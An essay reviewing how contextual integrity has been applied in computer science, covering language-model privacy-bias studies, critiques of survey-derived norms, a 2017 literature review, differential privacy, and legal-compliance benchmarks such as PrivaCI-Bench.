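Language models increasingly handle personal information, and they can answer the same questions as survey respondents. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu asked seven models to rate how acceptable information flows were on a five-point scale. One was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the other six were versions of Tulu 2, an open model, with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Some of the Tulu versions had extra training on human preferences, and others were quantized, meaning compressed to use fewer computing resources.

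The models' answers changed with the wording of the question and the order of the ratings on the scale. The researchers therefore gave the Tulu models 33 prompts per vignette, combining 11 wordings (the original and ten paraphrases) with three orders of the scale. They kept a vignette only if a model gave valid answers to at least 30 of the prompts and a majority of the answers agreed. For GPT-4o-mini, they used nine prompts and required valid answers to all of them. They did not average the answers, because an average of "strongly acceptable" and "strongly unacceptable" would look like a neutral opinion that the model had never given.

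This filter removes unstable answers from the results, but a deployed model still has to act on the discarded cases. A company auditing a chatbot would want to know how many cases were discarded, as well as the model's answers in the rest.

GPT-4o-mini rated many flows in the smart-home vignettes as acceptable, but it consistently rated those involving advertising or indefinite storage as unacceptable, along with most flows of audio or video. Most of the Tulu models rated flows from a fitness tracker to government intelligence agencies as unacceptable, with exceptions where the owner had consented. These answers resemble those of the human respondents in 2018.

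The models' answers also differed from one another, sometimes completely. The 7-billion-parameter models rated it strongly unacceptable for a fitness tracker to send its owner's heart rate to close family in an emergency, while the 13-billion-parameter models rated it strongly acceptable. The original and quantized versions gave opposite answers about posting the owner's eating habits to social media when the privacy policy allowed it.

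Shvartzshnaider and Duddu call the pattern in a model's judgments its "privacy bias", and they call the gap between those judgments and some expected standard the "privacy bias delta". To measure the gap, they used 98 vignettes adapted from Martin and Nissenbaum's, for which other researchers had collected human ratings. For this comparison, they averaged each model's answers, since the human ratings were averages too. Most models' answers differed from the human ratings on a large share of the vignettes.

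The 2024 version used consistent answers as evidence of attitudes in the training data. The evidence from quantized models weakens that inference, because compressing a model changes its answers without changing the data it learned from. *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2026) defines the bias by the model's responses and presents it as a measure for auditing. This claim is safer because it does not depend on where the responses came from. The 2024 results concern small models, and much larger ones may answer differently.

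### Whether a majority opinion is a norm

A model's distance from human ratings matters for privacy only if the ratings reflect norms. In 2016 Shvartzshnaider and colleagues said that they aimed to model social norms, unlike a crowdsourcing project that modelled preferences. But their questions asked each person for an opinion, and most people can share an opinion without any of them treating it as a rule. *Position*, which Shvartzshnaider wrote with Duddu in 2025, is more cautious. It says that crowdsourced preferences are not privacy norms and that surveys are a starting point for finding those norms.

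The samples are one reason for caution. With about 30 respondents per question, the margin of error near 50% is roughly 18 percentage points, so different respondents could have put many flows on the other side of the threshold. All the respondents in the education study were students or recent graduates, but its norms would bind professors, TAs and registrars. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues reply that they used Mechanical Turk only to simulate a working system, which would survey its own users. That would improve the match between respondents and the people affected, as long as the system surveyed staff as well as students.

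A larger sample would not protect minorities. One condition in the education survey was that the student was performing below a B-minus. Such a flow most affects weaker students, but the survey gave equal weight to everyone's vote, including people who would never be in that position. In another study by Martin and Nissenbaum, which Diamantis cites, women objected more than men to employers using marital status in job applications, a difference that a rule based on the average would hide. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte argue more generally that analyses based on norms overlook the particular privacy concerns of vulnerable people.

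Majorities can also reject flows that a context needs. According to *Position*, people may object to doctors reporting certain diseases to the authorities because it breaches confidentiality. A system that followed their answers would block the reports.

The most serious difficulty is habituation. Diamantis, a law professor, argues that if courts adopted contextual integrity as a legal standard, a company could move in small steps from accepted practices to ones that people would have rejected outright. No single step would look like a breach, and each would become the baseline for the next. Nissenbaum conceded in her 2009 book that the theory seems to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice".

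Diamantis thinks judges' mistakes would make this worse. If a court wrongly forbids a flow, the company can change a detail and try again, but if it wrongly permits one, people get used to the flow and the norm shifts to fit it, which makes the mistake hard to reverse. Diamantis calls this a one-way ratchet and suggests banning some practices outright, however accustomed people become to them. Diamantis does not claim that rival theories would do better, and accepts that they may erode privacy faster.

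Surveys could have the same ratchet effect without any court. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues present it as an advantage that their framework uses repeated surveys to update its rules as expectations change. If expectations have changed because people have given up objecting, the system will record their resignation as a new norm and start to enforce it. Asking people why they hold their views might help reveal this. A later survey about smart devices, described in *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons*, includes questions about where norms come from.

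The surveys provide some evidence against the bleakest version of this argument. Companies have used personal information for advertising for decades, but respondents in the smart-home and vaccination-certificate studies still objected to it. At least for this use, familiarity has not led people to approve, and a survey can show that a common practice lacks public support.

Defenders of the method can also point out that popular opinion is never the final authority in contextual integrity. Martin and Nissenbaum call it "but one determinant of legitimate privacy expectations", in a passage Diamantis quotes. Researchers measure what people accept now, then use the legitimacy test to judge whether people should accept it. On this view, the theory works properly in the disease-reporting example, because the purposes of healthcare override the survey results.

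This answers the objection to the theory better than the objection to the software. In the 2016 design, a flow that passes the threshold can go straight into the rules without a check on its legitimacy, though a designer could add one. *Position* recommends deliberation among experts and officials, and cites a proposal by Daniel Susser and Matteo Bonotti for "mini-publics", small groups of citizens who discuss an issue before judging it. Such groups could not discuss 1,411 flows one by one, so somebody would have to choose which ones they discuss. The 36 ties and 138 conflicts are obvious candidates. Flows that people have merely got used to are harder to pick out, because they may pass the vote easily.

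## What computer scientists used and what they left out

Nissenbaum's own projects took their norms from statutes and surveys. *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science* (Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum, 2017) reviewed how computer scientists in general had used the theory, covering 20 papers published from 2006 onwards. It examined how closely the papers followed contextual integrity and what the theory could gain from their attempts to build something with it.

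The three authors searched Google Scholar and the IEEE and ACM digital libraries, then followed citations to later work. They dropped papers that discussed privacy and context without drawing on Nissenbaum, and papers that contributed too little to computer science. Each author independently read every remaining paper and filled in the same template, and the three then compared answers. They had four questions: what problems researchers used the theory to solve, how those researchers handled its concepts, how they handled its ethics, and whether they added to it.

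On the first question, seven papers dealt with social platforms such as online social networks, five with formal models, four with user interfaces, three with technical platforms such as smart-home systems, and one with a decentralized system.

### Five ways of classifying "context"

In contextual integrity, a context is a sphere of social life, such as healthcare, but many of the 20 papers used the word differently. Researchers in ubiquitous computing, which puts computers into everyday objects, already used "context" to mean the circumstances of a particular person and device, such as their location and who is nearby. Policymakers used the word too. A White House report listed "Respect for Context" among its principles for consumer privacy, and one of the papers took its idea of context from the US Federal Trade Commission.

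Benthall and colleagues therefore classified each paper's use of the word on five dimensions. The counts below come from the tables that Benthall reprinted.

| Dimension | The two poles, with an example of each | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiality | Abstract (hospitals in general) or concrete (one hospital in Manhattan) | 8 abstract, 10 concrete, 2 both |
| Domain | Social (a class and its teacher) or technical (a language-learning app and its server) | 10 social, 4 technical, 6 both |
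| Stability | Fixed in advance (the Oval Office) or arising from what people do (a flash mob) | 14 fixed, 6 arising |
| Valence | Normative (a conference's code of conduct) or descriptive (its list of attendees) | 9 normative, 11 descriptive |
| Epistemology | Starting from a model (context is place, time and activity) or from data (patterns in messages) | 9 model, 10 data, 1 both |

Contextual integrity requires contexts to be abstract, social and normative. Only three papers used contexts that met all three conditions: the 2006 logic, Datta and colleagues' 2011 work on auditing, and the 2016 crowdsourcing study. Nissenbaum co-wrote the first and third, and Datta was her co-author on the first. By this measure, nobody outside her circle of collaborators had used the theory's own idea of a context. The measure is strict, and two more papers failed it only because their contexts were partly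 technical. Nissenbaum also helped classify the papers, including her own.

### Where the papers got their norms

A paper in the "normative" group treats norms as part of a context, but it may not explain why anyone should follow them. In contextual integrity, the test of legitimacy provides that explanation. Benthall and colleagues found that computer scientists did not engage with this part of the theory and drew on their own disciplines instead.

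Eleven papers relied on what users prefer or expect. Six relied on threat models, which are lists of possible attackers and what they could do. Five relied on law or an organization's policy, and four let users settle the norms by using the system. For example, Tierney and Subramanian proposed a library of ready-made contexts, with roles and access rules, that users could choose from. Some papers combined several sources, and one had no source that fit these categories.

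A threat model lets researchers start from cases that everyone agrees are violations, but it can miss harms that nobody listed. A statute supplies definite rules, but they can be unjust. A survey can measure expectations, but users can get used to almost anything. The two papers that Nissenbaum co-wrote also took their norms from these sources, one from law and the other from expectations, so ignorance of the theory can't fully explain the omission. More likely, nobody knew how to program a judgment about the purposes of healthcare.

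### Phone permissions and an agent that learns norms

Two of the papers show what researchers gained and lost by departing from the theory. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones that recorded every time an app used a protected resource, such as the phone's location. In one week the phones logged 27 million requests, about 100,000 per person per day. About 75% came from apps the user could not see at the time, mostly while the screen was off.

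The phones also recorded the circumstances of each request, including whether the app was visible and what the user had been doing. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from some of these moments and asked about their expectations. Of the participants who wanted to block a request, 53% said the app did not seem to need the information. The researchers used the answers to start designing a classifier that would predict when a user was likely to refuse, so that permission prompts would appear only then, because people stop reading prompts they see too often.

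This approach revealed details that an analyst working from the five parameters might overlook. People objected more to requests when the app was running in the background or the phone was locked. A defender of the theory could call "while the app is in use" a transmission principle, but a field study was needed to show that it mattered.

Wijesekera and colleagues did not consider what each app was for, so they could not say whether a health app, for instance, should collect location data at all. They also did not examine where the app's maker sent the data next. They defined a violation as a request that defies the user's expectations, so an intrusive request that everyone has come to expect would not count as a violation.

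In *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015), Criado and Such designed a software agent that learns norms from messages. It looks for groups of densely connected users and treats each group as a context. It sorts messages into topics and tracks how often each group mentions them. If a user is about to raise a topic that the group rarely discusses, the agent warns the user, who decides whether to go ahead. It makes exceptions for topics on which the people involved confide in each other, and for information that the group already has. It also warns users who are about to pass information from one group to another. In simulations, the agents learned the norms even when only a small proportion of users followed them.

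Benthall and colleagues singled this paper out as the only one to find norms in concrete interactions between people. The agent could learn the rules of a sports chat among colleagues, which no statute covers and a survey is unlikely to cover. But a flow can be rare and still appropriate. Employees rarely discuss serious illness at work, yet telling a manager about one may be proper. The exception for information that the group already has is also risky, because after one leak it would treat the next as acceptable. The agent also has to keep a record of all past messages, and the paper does not discuss who may read it.

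### Platforms and their operators

The company that runs a social network receives everything its users write, but the papers in the survey treated such companies as neutral channels. Benthall and colleagues traced part of this problem to contextual integrity itself, which has no account of infrastructure. They tentatively suggested an "operator context", with its own roles and norms for whoever runs a system.

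The theory also gives little guidance when one platform serves several contexts at once. Relatives, classmates and colleagues may all use the same network, and the norms of family life, education and work can conflict. Sayaf and colleagues gave the example of a photograph that people first see as a swimsuit advertisement, but that others treat as sexual after it moves to a different setting. Nissenbaum's theory can explain why the move is objectionable, but it has no rule for deciding whose norms apply when a single message belongs to two contexts.

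Chatbots have made both problems more pressing, because one person may ask the same system to correct an email, plan a diet and explain a diagnosis. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users type from the companies that run the models. More than three-quarters of the papers proposed a general method for every use, and all 11 publicly available tools they examined took the same approach. The researchers call contextual integrity "a distant ideal" for such tools, partly because applying it takes expertise in each domain.

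Ganesh and colleagues recommend separate deployments for separate uses, citing ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare as examples. Separation restores some of the boundaries between spheres, so a developer at least knows which norms are relevant. It does not settle the operator's role, because the same company still receives the data. They consider the objection that users who face too many specialized tools may choose none, and reply that a flawed general tool can be worse than nothing if it makes people feel safe enough to reveal more.

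*Position* points out that researchers may name a language model as the sender of information without specifying its role. An assistant that books a medical appointment for a patient might be acting as the patient's representative or as a service of the company that built it, and the norms for those two roles differ.

### Modelling contexts mathematically

Software that follows the norms of a sphere first has to recognize which sphere a situation belongs to, and the theory had no method for this. Benthall and colleagues imagined a program that sorts messages on a university's system into teaching, employment and social life, and suggested that machine learning might do the sorting.

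Tschantz and Nissenbaum took up this problem in a project sponsored by the US National Security Agency. They set out to define "situation" and "sphere" separately, show how the two are linked, and model how norms change over time. Because most contexts have a goal, they based their model of a sphere on the Markov decision process. This is a standard way to describe a system by its states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward that measures how good the results are.

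In a hypothetical healthcare example, the states could describe a patient's condition, the actions could include treatments and disclosures, and the reward could be recovery. One could then test a norm by calculating whether patients recover more often when everyone follows it. This would make the third layer of the legitimacy test, the purposes of the context, computable.

In April 2019 Tschantz and Nissenbaum reported that their model was not flexible enough to handle disagreements about the state of a system. A standard Markov decision process is in one definite state, but a doctor and a patient, for example, may disagree about whether the patient is ill.

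By October, Tschantz and Nissenbaum had revised the model so that values could also come from a "global context", which they added to represent deontological ethics, in which some acts are wrong whatever their results. If recovery were the only reward, secretly recording patients would be acceptable under the model whenever it helped to cure them.

Tschantz wrote a technical report, *A Mathematical Model of Contextual Integrity*, in 2023. Tschantz and Nissenbaum still had no account of where a context's purposes come from, so a model of this kind can help evaluate norms only after someone supplies those purposes.

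### Inferred and raw data

A norm may forbid a company to collect information about people's religion, but the company may be able to infer it from other data. Barth and colleagues' logic had rules for such inferences, but somebody had to write each rule in advance, whereas machine learning finds connections that nobody anticipated. Benthall and colleagues noted that none of the 20 papers used the mathematical tools that other privacy researchers had developed to limit inference.

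In her 2019 article, Nissenbaum compared the problem to a food chain, in which "higher-order" data are derived from "lower-order" data. The retailer Target, for example, used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. Companies tend to assume that if they may hold the purchase records, they may also hold whatever they infer from them. Many customers would say instead that the stricter norms for information about pregnancy should also cover purchases of vitamins.

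Nissenbaum argues that a flow of inferred information needs its own assessment, with its own five parameters and test of legitimacy, however sound the inference is. That assessment may sometimes justify stricter control of the information used to make the inference. She compares this to ammonium nitrate, an ordinary fertilizer that terrorists have used in bombs. In response, the US government proposed requiring buyers of large amounts to register.

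Low-level data such as mouse clicks are harder for the theory to handle, because no norm applies to a click until somebody knows whether it was made to order shoes or to search for "syphilis". Nissenbaum replies that rival theories only postpone the difficulty. For example, people who consent to the collection of meaningless signals do not know what they are agreeing to. This is a good argument against relying on consent, but it still gives the designer of a sensor no norm to apply when the data are collected.

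Nissenbaum worked with Benthall, Datta and Tschantz on one possible remedy, restricting data by origin as well as by type. Benthall developed this idea using causal models, which represent the processes that produce data and everything those data can reveal. A designer usually knows which sensor a signal came from, even if the signal's meaning becomes clear only later.

### Joining norms to differential privacy

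Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about an individual from the answer to a question about a whole database. It requires the answer to be almost as likely whether or not any one record is present. Formally, a randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all databases I and I′ that differ by one record and every set of answers O:

```
Pr[M(I) ∈ O]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[M(I′) ∈ O] + δ
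```

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. A common method is to add random noise to the answer. The scale of the noise is the most that one record can change the answer, divided by ε. In a count of patients, one record changes the answer by at most 1, so for ε = 0.5 the noise has a scale of 2. The published count will usually be off by a few patients, which hardly matters in a total of 5,000 but conceals whether any particular person was counted.

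Tschantz and Nissenbaum suggested treating differential privacy as one kind of transmission principle, but noted that it cannot express others, such as confidentiality or notice. In *PIMENTO*, Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026) instead use informational norms to decide who may ask for what, and differential privacy to limit how much the answer reveals.

Their system turns documents, such as doctors' notes, into a database. A language model then translates the written privacy policy into SQL views, which are stored queries that return only the records a norm permits. Staff can inspect these views before anyone uses them, and the language model makes no decisions about access afterwards. In the main example, a researcher on an approved HIV study may ask how many patients got worse after starting a new drug, but a budget analyst may not.

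Sadia and colleagues also define "contextual differential privacy". It treats as public any records that the norms already let the person receiving an answer see, so the noise has to hide only the rest. Answers can be more accurate if the records that would affect them most are among those the person may already see.

The system leaked nothing when the views correctly represented the policy, but it would consistently enforce the wrong norm if a view was wrong. The best language models scored only 89% on translating norms into views (by F1, a measure that penalizes both missing and extra results).

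In one mode, the system answers with a noisy count that includes records withheld under the norms. The budget analyst might then learn roughly how many patients have HIV. Differential privacy limits what this count reveals about any one patient, but it can't determine whether the analyst should have the figure. In Nissenbaum's theory, giving the analyst the figure is an additional flow of information that needs its own norm. Differential privacy would also have been little help to Target's customers, because the company already held each person's purchase records and didn't need to query a protected database.

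### The dispute over language models

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue in *Position* that researchers have applied contextual integrity inadequately to language models. They checked nine works against four tenets from Nissenbaum's 2019 article:

- Privacy is the appropriate flow of information. One work, a benchmark called CI-Bench, followed this tenet. The others equated privacy with ideas such as sharing as little as possible or obeying regulations.
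- Appropriate flows conform to social norms. None of the nine met this standard, because they all used substitutes such as laws or people's preferences.
- A description of a flow needs all five parameters. Seven works supplied them.
- The legitimacy test evaluates the norms. No work applied it or even mentioned it.

Much as in 2017, researchers adopt the five parameters and leave out the ethics. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu think this leads to wrong conclusions both about flows that follow the rules and about flows that break them. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal but still violate the stranger's privacy, and a new flow that breaks a rule may turn out to be valuable.

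They concede that the nine works are not obsolete. Researchers may use part of the theory, for instance to check compliance with a law, as long as they do not claim to be protecting privacy as the theory defines it. Without this concession, the argument would also count against the 2006 logic, which took its norms from statutes and left legitimacy aside. The objection is therefore stronger against work that overstates its claims than against work that uses only part of the theory.

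*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that appeared shortly afterwards, is a good test of the argument. Its 6,351 examples include court cases under HIPAA, enforcement cases under the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law), invented cases under the EU's AI Act, and about 70 privacy cases recorded by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Language models had to decide whether the law permitted the conduct, prohibited it or did not apply. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek R1, a leading open model of early 2025, was right on 89% of the HIPAA cases, 91% of the GDPR cases, 73% of the AI Act cases and 65% of the ACLU cases.

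The GDPR figure is less impressive than it looks. A program that always answered "prohibited" would score 78%, because 2,462 of the 3,137 examples are violations. The violations come from real cases and the permitted examples come from companies' privacy policies, so a model could also do well by telling the two kinds of text apart.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's criticisms largely apply to Li and colleagues, who take their norms from law and do not test their legitimacy. They do use all five parameters, but they reduce the transmission principle to purpose and consent, which leaves no obvious place for a duty of confidentiality or notice. Their weakest substitute for a norm is the company privacy policy. They treat these policies as examples of permitted flows, reasoning that companies write them carefully to satisfy regulators, but companies also have an interest in permitting themselves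 a great deal.

There is still a good case for benchmarks of this kind. Li and colleagues point out that court cases are realistic and detailed, and include professional judgments. Many earlier privacy tests only looked for personal identifiers, so they would have flagged a doctor who properly shared a patient's record. Survey answers are no closer to being norms than statutes are, and they change with the sample and the threshold. A hospital's chatbot also has to obey HIPAA, whatever its patients think of the law.

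The benchmark also provides some evidence that the theory's vocabulary is useful. Accuracy rose when the researchers gave the models the correct parameters for each case, especially for HIPAA and the ACLU cases, and rose again when they added the relevant legal text. When the models had to find the legal text with a simple search, results improved for HIPAA but generally got worse for the GDPR.

Li and colleagues cite Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's paper but don't answer its objection to using laws as norms. They do describe their benchmark as "targeted at legal compliance", which is close to the labelling that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu ask for.
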